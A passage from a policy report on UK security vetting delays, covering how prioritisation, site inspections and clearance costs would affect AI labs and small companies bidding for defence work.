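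The government could move lab staff to the front of the queue. Departments can mark up to 3% of their cases as priorities, and UKSV also fast-tracked cases to support Britain's response to the war in Ukraine. But other applicants then wait longer. When UKSV gave priority to new DV cases in 2022, the average time for renewals rose from 190 to 255 days in seven months.

Site inspections would be a smaller burden. More than 700 sites already hold FSC, so ten lab offices and data centres would add less than 1.5% to the total. It might be harder to find inspectors who understand how a lab trains and serves a model.

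### Delays and small companies

Companies complain about clearance even when UKSV meets its targets. The MP for Barrow, where Britain builds its nuclear submarines, said in an October 2025 Commons exchange, also headed *United Kingdom Security Vetting*, that some constituents had lost job offers at the shipyard because of delays. The technology trade body techUK (2025) called vetting and clearances "a practical barrier" for companies in defence and national security.

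New companies also face what *The UK contribution to European Security* (2025), Beyond the Vote's summary of evidence to the Defence Committee, calls a catch-22, because they need a project to get clearance but may need clearance to find out about the project. The MOD replied, in an April 2026 answer on Parallel Parliament, that companies can usually start bidding without clearance. That addresses the formal competition, but cleared companies can use earlier conversations to learn what the MOD is likely to want. An uncleared AI start-up might not hear of a SECRET problem that its model could solve.

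The MOD also said that it could not give a standard time for clearance, which makes it hard for a small company to plan. Suppose a start-up wins a contract that needs three engineers with DV, each costing £8,000 a month. If clearance takes three months and the company has no other work for them, it spends £72,000 before they can start on the contract. A six-month wait would double that. A large lab could give the engineers other work while they waited.

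Faster vetting would not be enough to open defence work to small companies. The industry witnesses at the Defence Committee had other complaints, including overlapping purchasing systems and very long contracts. One small company had an eight-page contract with SpaceX and a 90-page contract with the MOD for the same equipment.

Since closing the vetting transformation programme, the government has promised gradual improvements. The Cabinet Office set out three areas of work: simpler policies and processes, better digital systems and cyber security, and stronger assurance. The assurance work includes trials of Police National Database searches, according to Dunton. The idea came from the inquiry into the murder of Sarah Everard by Wayne Couzens, a serving police officer. In October 2025 Jarvis also promised more automation. This should help more with SC than with DV, because SC usually needs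 no interview and DV always does.
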